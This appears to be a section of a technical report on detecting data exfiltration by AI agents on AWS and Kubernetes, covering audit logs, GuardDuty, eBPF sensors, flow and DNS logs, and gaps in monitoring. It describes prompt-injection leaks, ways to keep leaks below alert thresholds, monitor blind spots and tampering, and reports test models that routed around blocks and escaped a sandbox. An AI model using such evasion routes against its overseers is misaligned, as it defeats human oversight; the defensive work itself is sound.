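A company can do most about the last premise, that the leak contains nothing forbidden or unusual. It can start with permissions. If the support agent never needs payment details, the company can keep them in a separate bucket that the agent's role cannot read. Any attempt to fetch them then produces an error in the log.

Fixed permissions can't limit the agent to the records it needs at a given moment, because over a year it may need almost any customer's record. The company can't remove access to customer 20817's record just because the agent doesn't need it this morning. Permissions tied to the open ticket solve this, but they require an extra program that has to identify the right customer every time.

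The leaks in Ben Naim's examples are easier to detect than the argument implies. In one, a support agent normally reads a table of tickets and sends about 40 emails a day of 200 to 800 bytes each. A planted instruction leads it to read 2,400 rows from a customer table and email a 28-kilobyte summary to an outside address. Both actions are authorised, but neither is normal. The agent has never used that table before, and the email is 35 times the size of the largest one it usually sends. Permissions limited to the tables it normally uses would have blocked the query.

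His conclusion that a monitor could catch this leak from behaviour alone is fair for this example, but a leak can be less conspicuous. An attacker who wanted only names and phone numbers, at about 80 bytes per customer, could fit ten customers in one 800-byte email. Leaking all 300 customers' details would take 30 emails, or one extra email a day for a month.

The order of an agent's actions can also be a clue. The March 2026 edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* advises security teams to watch for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as an agent reading a database and then immediately calling an outside service. This rule could be useful for an agent that only writes internal reports. But the support agent reads a record and sends something to a customer on nearly every ticket, so the rule would constantly trigger alerts on its normal work.

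A leak can also become part of an agent's regular activity. Mandiant's testers planted a lasting instruction in a user's profile, and the agent then emailed the testers private data every time that user logged in. If a company had started measuring the agent's usual behaviour after this began, its baseline would have included the emails.

### How large a leak has to be

The volume of reads can give a leak away, but only if the leak is large compared with the ordinary variation from day to day. Suppose the support agent's daily total, which averages 4,000 reads, has a standard deviation of 600, so that a typical day is some hundreds of reads above or below the average. To see how far a leak moves the total, divide the extra reads by 600:

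- 300 extra reads: 300 / 600 = 0.5 standard deviations
- 30,000 extra reads: 30,000 / 600 = 50 standard deviations

If the daily totals follow a bell curve, the agent makes at least 4,300 reads on about 31% of days even when there is no leak. An analyst who investigated each of those days would do so about twice a week and nearly always find nothing. An alert set at three standard deviations above the mean would go off at 5,800 reads. A 300-record leak would trigger it only on a day when the agent also made at least 5,500 other reads, which happens on about 0.6% of days.

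A leak of 30,000 records raises an average day's total from 4,000 to 34,000, which is above any sensible alert threshold. The increase might have a legitimate explanation, such as a bulk address check, but the log would at least give reviewers a reason to ask.

A patient attacker could take the same 30,000 records at 300 a day over 100 days. No single day would stand out, but the average over the whole period might. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of a 100-day average is 600 / √100 = 60, so a lasting increase of 300 a day is five standard deviations. However, 7.5% growth in the company's business would produce the same increase.

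Counting reads over shorter periods can reveal a fast leak that doesn't stand out in the daily total. The agent's 4,000 reads a day average about 2.8 a minute, so if it makes the 300 extra reads within one minute, that minute has more than 100 times the average. The method is less useful if the agent spreads those reads over a day, because they then add only about one every five minutes.

A leak looks like normal activity in the log only if it is small enough. How small depends on how much the workload varies, how the company groups the requests, and how many false alarms its analysts will tolerate. A company that groups requests by ticket could notice 300 extra reads that a company counting by day would miss.

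### An intrusion that the logs did show

Misuse can look abnormal even when the credentials are valid. On 28 November 2025, outsiders used stolen credentials to enter a company's AWS account. Brucato and Clark, who work for the security vendor Sysdig, analysed the attack in detail. The outsiders apparently had help from language models, but did not take over any of the company's AI agents.

They found the credentials in public storage buckets that held data for AI models. The credentials belonged to a user who could read widely across the account and change programs in Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs on demand. Up to this point the intruders had valid credentials and real permissions, much like the support agent. Then they did a number of things that were far from ordinary:

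- They listed resources across at least ten AWS services, and tried to assume roles with names that suggested administrator rights, at first without success.
- They replaced the code of an existing Lambda function three times, until it created new access keys for an administrator.
- They took over four existing users by creating new keys for them, and created a fifth user, "backdoor-admin", with full administrator rights.
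- They called nine different AI models on Bedrock, after checking whether model invocation logging was on (it was off).
- They tried five times to start one very expensive type of machine for AI work, failed because AWS had none available, and then started a less powerful one.

CloudTrail records management events by default, including creating keys and users, changing a function's code and calling Bedrock models through the usual endpoint. Brucato and Clark call it a red flag when someone invokes Bedrock models that nobody in the account normally uses. With invocation logging off, the logs would have lacked the prompt text, but the model names were enough to show that something was odd.

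The intruders made some effort to hide. They used a tool that changed their source address for every request, which defeats a search that groups requests by address. They also spread their work over 19 identities (five users and 14 sessions under six roles), which makes it harder to reconstruct what they did. But creating new keys for an administrator is suspicious from any address, and a service that always used one address would look strange if it suddenly used hundreds.

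Sysdig sells rules that match many of these steps, and its researchers already knew there had been an attack when they examined the records. Their report is good evidence that the traces existed, but not that an average security team would have noticed them at the time, particularly since the intruders had administrator rights within eight minutes.

The November intrusion differs from the Mandiant test mostly because the attackers started with different access. The November intruders had limited rights and had to create keys, change code and try out roles to get more. Mandiant's testers had an assistant that could already read everything they wanted, so they needed no new permissions. The support agent in case 1 can also read every record from the start. If the November intruders had only copied the files that their first user could read, they would have left far less evidence.

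### What the audit log shows in each case

The table shows the result for each of the three versions of the leak, assuming that CloudTrail records reads of the customer bucket and that all five pods share one role.

| Case | The 300 reads | The transfer to the wrong person or place |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Ordinary output | Ordinary | Unrecorded if the agent sends a reply outside AWS; ordinary if it writes to an approved bucket that CloudTrail covers |
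| 2: New program and unfamiliar host | Ordinary | Unrecorded |
| 3: Credentials used elsewhere | Often distinguishable | The same event as the read |

In case 2 the most suspicious part of the leak, the new program's connection to the outside host, is missing from the audit log.

Case 3 is different because the thief makes the requests. S3 sends each file to the requester, so the source address in the record is also the first place the data went. A company that knows which addresses its pods use can search for requests by SupportAgentRole from any other address. If it also wrote a policy rejecting such requests, the thief's attempts would appear as errors.

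GuardDuty has findings for stolen credentials, but they depend on where the credentials came from. If they came from a machine on EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service, GuardDuty reports when someone uses them from outside AWS. A thief could avoid this finding by using the credentials from a machine in another AWS account, until AWS added a second finding for that case in January 2022 (AWS, 2022).

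AWS has since extended this type of detection to Lambda and to ECS, its own container service, which is separate from Kubernetes. Usuda (2026), in *Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, tested the ECS detection in July in a single trial with a simple setup. He took the credentials from a running container and used them from a machine outside AWS, and GuardDuty reported credential exfiltration. The two requests he made from outside, to list users and to list buckets, both failed, perhaps for lack of permission, so GuardDuty can report stolen credentials even when the requests made with them fail.

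The support agent runs on EKS under the pod's own role. AWS lists stolen-credential findings for EC2, Lambda and ECS, but none for a Kubernetes pod's role. The EC2 findings could apply if the pod used the credentials of the machine it runs on. Because the pod has its own role, the company has to rely on more general findings or search for unfamiliar addresses itself.

The general finding Exfiltration:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior covers only management operations, such as copying a whole database, so reads of single files would not trigger it. Exfiltration:S3/AnomalousBehavior is more relevant because it uses data events. It has high severity by default, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types*, and a company gets it by enabling GuardDuty's S3 Protection. GuardDuty compares a caller's activity with that caller's established baseline. AWS's examples of unusual behaviour for these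 S3 findings include a caller with no history of using S3 and a request from an unusual location. The second example could describe case 3, but neither describes case 1, in which the usual caller reads the usual bucket from the usual place.

A changed address strongly suggests that credentials were stolen, but does not prove it. Some companies route their traffic through an office network or another AWS account, and AWS warns that this can produce findings about stolen credentials when nobody has stolen anything. GuardDuty also stops reporting a remote host or account after observing continued activity from it, because it then treats the activity as expected. A thief whose first few requests go unnoticed may therefore produce no further findings of that type.

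The address may not change at all. Someone who has broken into another machine on the company's network can use the agent's credentials from there, and the requests may reach AWS through the same gateway as the agent's. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which the attackers' traffic left from the victim's addresses and so looked legitimate. If whoever stole the support agent's credentials did the same, the reads in case 3 could look as ordinary as those in case 1.

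## What runtime monitoring inside the container adds

The audit logs do not record the new program in case 2 or its connection to an unfamiliar host. Both happen on the machine that runs the pod, where runtime monitoring collects its evidence.

Monitoring inside containers usually relies on one sensor per machine. A program in any container must make a system call, a request to the machine's shared kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. A sensor attached to the kernel can therefore cover every pod on the machine without changes to the agent's code.

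### From system call to alert

An event normally goes through five steps:

1. A program makes a system call. To start the data-transfer program curl, for example, the agent's code gives the kernel the program's path and arguments.
2. The call reaches a point in the kernel where the sensor has attached an eBPF program, which copies the details. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, by a company that sells Kubernetes security software, lists such points for file access, program starts and network connections.
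3. The eBPF program puts the copy in a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that an ordinary program on the machine keeps emptying. In Falco, a library called libscap does this, as Douglas (2025) of Sysdig and Falco's own glossary explain.
4. The sensor adds names. The kernel can supply a process number and a container's identifier, and the sensor looks up the matching pod and its labels.
5. A rule or a model judges the event. Falco's *Getting Started* describes a comparison with a set of rules. Google Cloud also runs a language-processing model over the Bash and Python scripts that an agent executes.

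Tetragon evaluates events partly in the kernel, where its eBPF programs pass on only those that match a policy. This saves a lot of work when a program makes thousands of reads and writes, but an investigator can't later look up an event that the filter dropped.

### The events in case 2

If the new program is curl, a sensor that covers processes, files and connections might record the following (the values are fictional):

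| Time | Program | Started by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:31:07.204 | python3 (the agent) | Container start | Writes /tmp/batch.json |
| 09:31:07.911 | sh | python3 | Starts, with a curl command to run |
| 09:31:07.915 | curl | sh | Starts, with /tmp/batch.json and drop.example.net in its arguments |
| 09:31:07.923 | curl | sh | Opens /tmp/batch.json for reading |
| 09:31:07.960 | curl | sh | Connects to 203.0.113.77, port 443 |
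| 09:31:08.412 | curl | sh | Exits without an error |

The "started by" column gives the process lineage, the chain of parent and child processes. It connects curl to the agent's own process, so an investigator can rule out that an engineer ran curl from a shell in the pod. The arguments include the file and the host. If the program had read its destination from a settings file, the host would not appear in the arguments, but the connection event would still contain the address.

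Tetragon's documentation shows a real event of this kind, in which the shell bash runs curl in a pod. The event includes curl's arguments and start time, the pod's name and labels, the container image, and similar details for bash. Bash had replaced itself with curl in the same process, so the two have the same process number. Tetragon still lists both because it gives every program start its own identifier. By contrast, the runtime sensor in Elastic's staged attack missed two programs that had replaced themselves in the same way.

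A connection event does not prove that data left the machine. In Tetragon's network example, curl connects to a web server but exits with code 60 before requesting the page, because it cannot verify the server's certificate. To establish that the 300 records left in case 2, an investigator would want to know how many bytes curl sent.

### An example rule

A rule to catch case 2 could look like this in plain pseudocode:

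```
when a process opens a network connection
  if it runs in a support-agent pod
  and it is not the agent's own main process
  and the destination is not on the approved list
then send an alert with the pod, program, arguments,
     parent process and destination
```

The exception for the main process keeps the rule from firing when the agent contacts S3, the model provider and the mail system, as it does all day. The exception should identify that process by its process ID or its place in the process lineage, not by name. A Python script that the agent writes and runs also appears as a process named python3, so a rule that exempted that name would miss it.

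The same exception leaves a gap if the agent has a tool for web requests, because its main process can then send the records to the unfamiliar host without starting another process. A company could drop the exception and rely on the approved list alone, but it would then get an alert whenever the agent opened a new website for a legitimate reason.

### What Falco, Tetragon and Tracee record

Falco reads system calls and sends an alert when one matches a rule. The Falco project's rules overview lists 25 "stable" rules, 27.78% of the total, which implies about 90 rules. Falco loads only the stable rules by default. They cover actions such as reading password files, searching for private keys and connecting to the Kubernetes API server from a container.

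Falco's *Default Rules* gives the status of several rules that bear on a leak by an agent:

| What the rule looks for | Maturity | Active by default |
|---|---|---|
| A shell in a container with a terminal attached | Stable | Yes |
| File copy programs such as scp or rsync | Incubating | No |
| Downloads with curl or wget | Incubating | No |
| A package manager running in a container | Incubating | No |
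| Any outgoing connection by an interpreted program, such as one in Python | Sandbox | No |
| A connection to a destination outside an approved list | Deprecated | No |

Falco's maintainers explain the choice in their notes. They write that network rules are often "the only definitive evidence" but can produce a lot of noise unless a company first studies what its workloads normally do. The active rule about shells would probably not help either, because it is meant to detect people who open a session with kubectl exec, and an agent's shell tool often runs commands without a terminal.

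A new installation of Falco might therefore raise no alert in case 2 if curl was already part of the container's image. (Falco has a separate rule for programs that someone adds to a container and then runs.) Falco passes on only the events that match a rule, so an investigator would later find no record of case 2, even though the sensor had processed every event in the table above.

Tetragon's defaults are more useful for a later investigation. It records every program start outside Kubernetes' own system namespace, so from the day it is installed, its log would show curl starting, with the host in its arguments. Recording file access and network connections requires additional policies. The example policies in its documentation report reads of files such as the one that holds password hashes, and connections that leave the cluster.

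Tetragon can attach to almost any kernel function, not just to system calls. According to its documentation, this avoids a weakness of system-call tracing, which is that a program can change the data after the sensor has read it.

Tracee, an open-source tool from Aqua Security, also uses eBPF to record what programs do. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, part of a Kubernetes course, describes it as based on the same idea as Falco and Tetragon.

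### The cloud providers' detectors

GuardDuty also has a runtime part, called Runtime Monitoring. Ben Naim (2026), in *AI Agent Security Framework on AWS EKS*, describes it as an eBPF sensor that AWS installs on a cluster as an add-on. By his account, it detects known threats inside containers:

- reverse shells (shells that take their commands from someone else's machine over the network)
- programs that mine cryptocurrency
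- theft of credentials
- suspicious programs.

He adds that it has no description of how each agent normally behaves, so it would catch an agent that starts a shell but not one that makes 500 S3 reads in an hour instead of its usual five. ARMO sells a product to fill that gap. The comparison is a little unfair to GuardDuty, because its separate S3 Protection does check such reads against the caller's past activity. Starting a shell is a poor sign of an attack if the agent's job is to fix bugs.

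If he is right about the runtime part, GuardDuty would be most likely to detect case 2 when the new program or its destination was already known to be malicious. It could miss an ordinary copy of curl that contacts a website registered yesterday, because there may be no record of either being malicious.

Google's Agent Platform Threat Detection covers agents on Google's agent hosting service and groups its detectors by where their evidence comes from. Its documentation lists 35 runtime detectors and 14 control-plane detectors, all in preview. The runtime detectors rely on a watcher process that collects information about processes, scripts and libraries in the agent's environment. Most of the control-plane detectors read audit logs, but two, for port scanning and for fetching a token from the metadata service, read the agent's own output.

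Only one of the 35 runtime detectors is labeled "exfiltration", and it reports programs that copy files to other machines. The runtime detectors mainly detect an attacker's tools and techniques, such as reverse shells, encoded scripts, attempts to escape the container and programs on a threat list. Five of the 14 control-plane detectors are labeled "exfiltration", and they cover BigQuery and Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service. A leak through an ordinary database export would therefore have to be detected from the audit logs.

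Several of Google's runtime detectors could catch case 2. One reports a shell started by a program that doesn't normally start shells, and another checks web addresses in a program's arguments against Google's list of unsafe sites. But Google says the service stores nothing when it finds no incident, so if no detector flags the new program, a company that learns of the leak a week later will find no runtime record of it in the service.

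### Alerting and blocking

Falco "pages, it doesn't block", as iximiuz Labs' course puts it, so a person or another program has to act on its alerts. Falco can forward alerts to such a program, but curl may have finished before either responds. In the example above, curl ran for half a second.

Blocking has to happen in the kernel, before or during the system call. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two methods:

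- It can override the call, so that the kernel never carries it out and the program receives an error.
- It can send the program a signal that kills it.

Killing a program may not stop the operation it has already started. For example, a program killed while writing to a file may still have written the data, so Tetragon's documentation recommends using both methods together when the operation must not complete. Tetragon also has an option to keep such a policy in force after it stops running.

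In the documentation's example, a policy forbids connections that leave the cluster. When curl tries to open an outside website, Tetragon kills it, but connections to services inside the cluster still work. The same rule would stop case 2, but it would also cut the support agent off from S3 and from a model provider outside the cluster, unless the company made exceptions for them.

An agent can also try to get around a block, because the model receives the error and may choose another way to do the same thing. Elastic describes an example in its analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI models that OpenAI was testing tried to reach a cloud service that supplies credentials. When an approved list of web addresses stopped them, they switched to reading files on the machine they had reached. A company that blocks curl should therefore expect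 the agent to try Python next, and should apply the rule to destinations instead of program names.

Blocking can be simple for a support agent with no shell tool. Tigera suggests letting such an agent start only the programs on a list, or none at all. This hardly affects an agent that never starts other programs in its normal work, and it stops the version of case 2 that uses curl. A coding agent could not do its job under this restriction.

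### Network flow and DNS logs

A company can also collect evidence from the network, without a sensor on the machine. For example, Ben Naim explains that AWS's VPC Flow Logs record the addresses and ports at both ends of a connection, the protocol and the number of bytes. In case 2, if each record is 1 KB, the log could show that the pod sent about 300 KB to 203.0.113.77. The runtime connection event did not include a byte count.

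The flow log does not record which program opened the connection. The agent's main process, curl and a script the agent wrote all use the pod's address, and their traffic can look the same. The log also doesn't record what they sent. In Ben Naim's example, an agent transfers 2.3 MB to OpenAI's API, and an analyst cannot tell from the log whether this was a legitimate request or a leak of everything in the agent's context. At 1 KB each, 300 customer records would make up only 13% of that transfer.

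His example gives the destination as a host name, but flow logs record numerical addresses. To get the name, an investigator usually needs a DNS log, which records the lookups that programs make to turn names into addresses. The name can matter because large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated websites from the same addresses.

A DNS log doesn't record how much data was sent, and a lookup doesn't mean that a connection followed. A program that already has the IP address makes no lookup. In Kubernetes, pods usually send their lookups to a DNS server inside the cluster, which passes them on. A log kept outside the cluster may therefore list that server as the source instead of the pod. The company can avoid this by logging lookups on the cluster's DNS server.

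Neither log normally contains any of the stolen data. But an attacker can encode the data in host names under a domain they control, so that each lookup delivers a piece of it. The DNS log then contains the stolen data as a long run of strange names.

### What runtime monitoring shows in each case

The table assumes that the company records process starts, file access and connections, and keeps the records whether or not a rule matches.

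| Case | Runtime events | Flow and DNS logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Ordinary output | Usually ordinary | Usually ordinary |
| 2: New program and unfamiliar host | Distinguishable | Distinguishable by the destination |
| 3: Credentials used elsewhere | The theft may be distinguishable; the later use is unrecorded | The later use is unrecorded |

In case 1, the agent's main process reads the records from S3 and sends the reply, as it does on every ticket. It starts no new program and contacts no new host. Both connections are encrypted, so a sensor that monitors system calls can record the addresses and perhaps the amount of data, but not the text. Tigera, which sells this kind of monitoring, says that eBPF can't interpret a prompt or read an encrypted request. Some tools can read the text by attaching to the encryption library, but they still have to determine whether the recipient was entitled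 to it.

Runtime events can be less informative than CloudTrail data events here. A program often sends many requests over one connection, so 300 reads from S3 might produce 300 data events but only a few connection events, and only the data events would identify the customers.

Runtime monitoring helps most in case 2. The support agent has no history of starting curl or contacting that host, and the process lineage links the two actions. If a coding agent that runs curl 200 times a day produced the same six events, only their destination would be unusual.

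Whether runtime monitoring can detect case 3 depends on how the thief gets the credentials. A program must make system calls to read the pod's token file or request credentials from the Pod Identity helper. The agent's own software also does this legitimately, so the useful sign is an unfamiliar program doing it. If the agent instead writes its credentials into a log or a reply, the sensor records a write that looks like any other.

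Falco has an incubating rule for detecting credential theft through the cloud metadata service. It matches connections to 169.254.169.254, where machines on EC2 get their credentials. The Pod Identity helper uses a different address, so the rule would not match a program that requests the support agent's credentials unless the company added that address.

The company's sensors and flow logs don't cover later use of the credentials on another machine, so CloudTrail has to cover it. Elastic therefore recommends combining the two layers, with runtime rules to detect the collection of credentials and audit-log rules to detect their use.

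### Watching outcomes instead of trusting the agent

Agents that run many commands produce many alerts, and a tired analyst may set the system to ignore everything the agent starts. Elastic calls this "whole-tool trust" and advises against it. In case 2, curl is a descendant of the agent's process, so this exception would also hide the leak.

Elastic's advice comes from its study of the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved about 17,600 recorded actions over roughly five days. The intruding models prepared a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing programs reveal local files, including secrets, and then run the models' code. The resulting commands could appear under the program's legitimate identity, and an exception for everything the program started would have covered them.

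Elastic recommends alerts for outcomes that matter whichever program causes them:

- A program collects credentials from files or from its environment settings.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, which the audit logs can show.
- A newly created program, or one related to an AI tool, contacts an unfamiliar destination, often after encoding the data or splitting it up.
- An AI tool arranges for something to keep running or to start again later, which security teams call persistence.

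It also includes a data-processing program or web service that starts a shell or a download program. Exceptions should be narrow, for example allowing repeated package installations only on a machine that builds software.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Elastic sells the rules it recommends. It matched them to public accounts of the intrusion and tested a related product on a replay with mock data. It does not claim complete coverage, and it gives no figures for how many attacks the rules would catch or how many false alarms they would cause.

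False alarms are the main problem when agents legitimately run shells and fetch packages. A shell started by a dataset processor is suspicious, but an agent with a shell tool starts shells routinely. If a company had 50 coding agents that each installed packages 40 times a day, a rule that flagged every installation would produce 2,000 alerts a day. If 1% of those installations contacted a host the agent had never used, a rule that flagged only unfamiliar hosts would produce 20. Someone would still have to investigate those 20 alerts each day, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

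Malicious activity is also easy to hide in package installation, because many packages run their own scripts during installation, and these may download more files from other hosts. A malicious package can use the same step to send secrets out. Falco has a rule for network programs that start during the installation of JavaScript packages, but it belongs to the "sandbox" group, which a default Falco installation does not load.

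Outcome rules miss leaks to approved destinations. The models that broke into Hugging Face sent their commands and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, and sometimes through datasets on Hugging Face itself. An agent that publishes code every day may already have a service like these on its approved list.

A company can reduce the number of unfamiliar destinations by having its agents fetch all packages from one internal server, which downloads them from the internet and keeps copies. A connection to any other destination during an installation is then much more suspicious. The server itself also needs protection. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in this kind of package server.

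## Missing events, managed services and tampering

The runtime evidence in case 2 is reliable only if the sensor records the new program and the agent can't remove the record afterwards. The first requirement is completeness, which means the record contains every relevant event. The second is integrity, which means the workload can't alter the record.

A log can have integrity without being complete, and vice versa. CloudTrail with data events turned off has good integrity, but it contains none of the support agent's reads. The agent's own software may log every tool call, but to a file that the agent can edit.

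### Who controls the machine

An eBPF sensor has to load programs into the machine's kernel, which only someone who controls the machine can allow. A company that runs Kubernetes itself controls every machine in the cluster, including those that run the API server, so it can install sensors on all of them. On EKS, AWS runs the API server, so the company can't install a sensor there, but it can still install one on the virtual machines where the pods usually run.

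With serverless containers, such as AWS Fargate, the company supplies a container and AWS runs the machine. On Lambda, the company supplies a function, and AWS starts an environment for it when a request arrives. A fully managed agent service may also provide the agent's loop, its tools or the place where its code runs. The company can't access the host's kernel in any of these services, so it can't install Falco or Tetragon.

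The table shows the position on AWS, which warns that support can vary by region.

| Where the agent runs | Can the company install its own sensor on the machine? | What GuardDuty offers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run Kubernetes on EC2 | Yes | A sensor for EC2 machines |
| EKS on EC2 | Yes | A sensor |
| EKS on the company's own machines (Hybrid Nodes) | Yes | No sensor |
| EKS on Fargate | No | No sensor |
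| ECS on EC2 | Yes | A sensor that the company installs |
| ECS on Fargate | No | A sensor that AWS attaches |
| Lambda | No | Analysis of network activity |
| Agents hosted on Bedrock or AgentCore | No | Analysis of CloudTrail data events |

AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring* explains that the sensor first supported only EKS and that AWS later extended it to EC2 and ECS on Fargate. AWS's *Prerequisites for Amazon EKS cluster support* still excludes EKS on Fargate. If the company moved the support agent there to avoid managing servers, it would lose the record of curl starting in case 2. It could still use CloudTrail to see the reads and flow logs to see the connection.

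GuardDuty may not produce every kind of finding on a supported machine. For instance, it currently can't generate DNS-related runtime findings on Linux kernel 6.1. AWS also says it can't guarantee the sensor's value on operating systems it hasn't verified. A company can check its own setup by starting a harmless program in a pod and looking for the event.

When a company runs ECS containers on EC2 machines it manages, it also downloads, installs and manages the sensor, according to AWS's *Runtime Monitoring for EC2 workloads on Amazon ECS*. On Fargate, where AWS runs the machines, GuardDuty attaches the sensor as a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the first. This requires Linux and a recent version of the Fargate platform.

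AWS's *Deploying the security agent to Amazon ECS on Fargate* describes two ways in which a container can end up without a sensor:

- If the sidecar fails to start, the company's container runs anyway. GuardDuty can't add a sidecar later, so containers that were already running when the company enabled monitoring also lack one until something replaces them.
- A tag on the cluster can tell GuardDuty to leave it alone. AWS advises companies to restrict who can change this tag.

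Letting the container run without its sidecar keeps the service available, but it means that a working agent is not necessarily a monitored one.

For Lambda, GuardDuty looks for suspicious traffic in the functions' network activity logs. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Lambda Protection*, GuardDuty filters these logs, analyses the part relevant to threats, and does not make them accessible in the customer's account. A company may therefore get an alert without the records behind it. If there was no alert, an investigator who learns of a leak a month later cannot get any record of the traffic from GuardDuty. To keep its own traffic records, the company can connect its functions to its own network on AWS and store flow logs there.

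For hosted agents, AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes using CloudTrail data events to detect unusual model calls, inputs designed to run up costs, and direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes the prompt. The injection finding also requires one of Bedrock's guardrails. None of the three fits case 1 well, since the agent calls its usual model and any planted instruction would come from a ticket. Google Cloud instead runs a watcher process inside the environment of the agents it hosts.

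None of this covers an agent the security team doesn't know about, for example one that an employee set up in a forgotten account. Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS announced a preview of Continuum for agents, which inventories a company's AI agents and separates known agents from "shadow" ones.

### AWS's code interpreter sandbox

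Some agents run the code they write in a sandbox, a separate environment that limits what the code can reach. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes one such service, which includes CloudTrail logging. AWS runs the machines, so customers depend on its description of what the sandbox blocks.

AWS originally advertised the service's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025 the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that DNS lookups could still leave the sandbox. According to BeyondTrust (2026), AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust disclosed the problem publicly in March 2026, after which Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS considered the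 behaviour intentional. AWS closed this route in April.

AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access", including to S3. AWS's compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, does not classify Sandbox mode as a private network mode.

A company that relied on the original wording might have seen no need to log network traffic, since a sandbox with no external access can't send anything out. The third option, VPC mode, connects the interpreter to the company's own network on AWS. It takes more work to set up, but it lets the company keep its own flow and DNS logs.

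### Events dropped under load

Even a sensor that is running properly can lose events. If events arrive faster than the sensor's program can empty the ring buffer, the buffer fills up. The usual design then discards new events, because making every program on the machine wait for the sensor would slow down the workloads.

Suppose the buffer holds 8 MB and an average event takes 200 bytes, so the buffer has room for 40,000 events. If the machine produces 200,000 events a second and the sensor stops reading for half a second, 100,000 events arrive and 60,000 are lost. In case 2, curl ran for only half a second, so a pause during that time could leave most of its activity unrecorded.

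Losses spread evenly over time would do less harm. If the sensor lost 1% of events at random, the chance of losing at least one of the six events in case 2 would be 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%, and the chance of losing all six would be negligible. But if the one missing event were for the shell that started curl, an investigator might be unable to connect curl to the agent.

This can happen even when the support agent isn't busy, because another pod may be producing most of the events. The sensor also has limited resources. AWS lists a maximum of one processor core and 1 GB of memory for GuardDuty's sensor on EKS, and newer versions let customers configure these values.

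Falco counts the events it drops, and can log the loss, send an alert or shut itself down. By default, it reports a loss only when it drops more than 10% of the events in a second, so a steady 1% loss would go unreported. Tetragon publishes counts of lost events for other monitoring software to collect.

Companies should keep these counts along with the events. An investigator who finds no trace of curl at 09:31 can be much more confident that it did not run if the sensor dropped no events that minute. If the sensor dropped 60,000 events, the counter will not show which ones. A larger buffer helps reduce losses during short bursts, as does filtering events in the kernel, which Tetragon does.

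Other records can lose events too:

- The Kubernetes API server can send audit events to another system in batches. It holds them in a limited buffer and drops new ones if the buffer fills up. A company that runs its own API server can make it reject requests that it fails to log, but a fault in the logging may then stop the cluster from accepting changes.
- AWS marks a flow log when it has skipped some records. Flow logs also leave out lookups that go to Amazon's own DNS server. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for hosted coding agents, combines flow logs with DNS logs.

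Researchers have also found activity that some sensors and sandboxes miss even under normal conditions.

### Work that starts under another parent

A sensor can also miss events because it is watching the wrong processes. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, when they tested attacks on four general-purpose agents, including the popular OpenClaw. They attached an eBPF monitor to the agent's process to observe whether each attack had worked.

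A monitor that watches only the agent's own process can miss what its child processes do. Following the child processes too solves part of the problem, but some agents run tools in Docker containers. To start a container, the agent sends a request to Docker's background service, which starts the container's processes under a different parent. A monitor that follows only the agent's descendants will not record them.

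The researchers extended their monitor to follow new child processes and all Docker-related commands on the machine. They report that this covered every combination of agents, sub-agents and containers in their tests. But each agent had its own virtual machine, so any Docker activity there probably belonged to that agent. On a shared machine, the same method would also collect other workloads' activity.

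Falco and Tetragon avoid the basic problem by monitoring every container on the machine. But if a coding agent uses Kubernetes to run its code in a new pod, Kubernetes may place the pod on another machine. If that machine has no sensor, there is no runtime record of the code, although the Kubernetes audit log can still record the request that created the pod.

### Who can alter each record

The table compares three records. It assumes ordinary container settings and a CloudTrail trail that stores its files in the same AWS account as the agent.

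| What the intruder controls | Log file inside the agent's container | Runtime sensor | CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program in the container | Can often edit it | Cannot edit its events | Cannot edit it |
| The whole machine | Can edit it | Can stop it or falsify new events | Cannot edit it |
| The AWS account, as administrator | Can usually get access to it | Can usually remove it | Can stop the trail and delete its files |

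The agent's own log is the weakest of these. Pirch and colleagues found that someone who could send messages to the agent could get its log files altered in three of the four systems. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts, mostly with the recommended default settings. These agents typically run on a user's own machine, and a company could protect a support agent's log better. The researchers recommend letting only the agent's runtime write to the log and using storage that is append-only or reveals tampering.

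Such logs also leave out a lot of detail. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports Sysdig's claim that about seven processes appear at the kernel level for every action in an agent's log. The article doesn't say how many agents the company measured or what they were doing.

Sysdig also claims that its product keeps a record at the kernel that "a compromised or rogue agent cannot tamper with". This is reasonable for an agent confined to a container. The agent can write in its reply that it never ran curl, but it can't remove the event from the kernel or reach the sensor's files, which are outside its container. It can still give its programs and files misleading names, which the sensor will record as they are.

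The claim doesn't hold if the intruder takes full control of the machine, because they can then stop the sensor, change its rules or tamper with the events it sends. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software may let a program escape its container.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a security system for agents, counts 37 published vulnerabilities in standard Docker containers over ten years, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10. It counts one for containers with a user-space kernel, a protective layer such as gVisor that handles most of a program's system calls itself. These counts partly reflect how closely people have examined each product and don't show how often attacks succeed.

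They assume that an agent will eventually become malicious and can launch sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. They therefore put a protective layer between the agent and the host's kernel, which they assume can be compromised. They also assume that this layer has no flaws, though they acknowledge that flawless software doesn't exist in practice.

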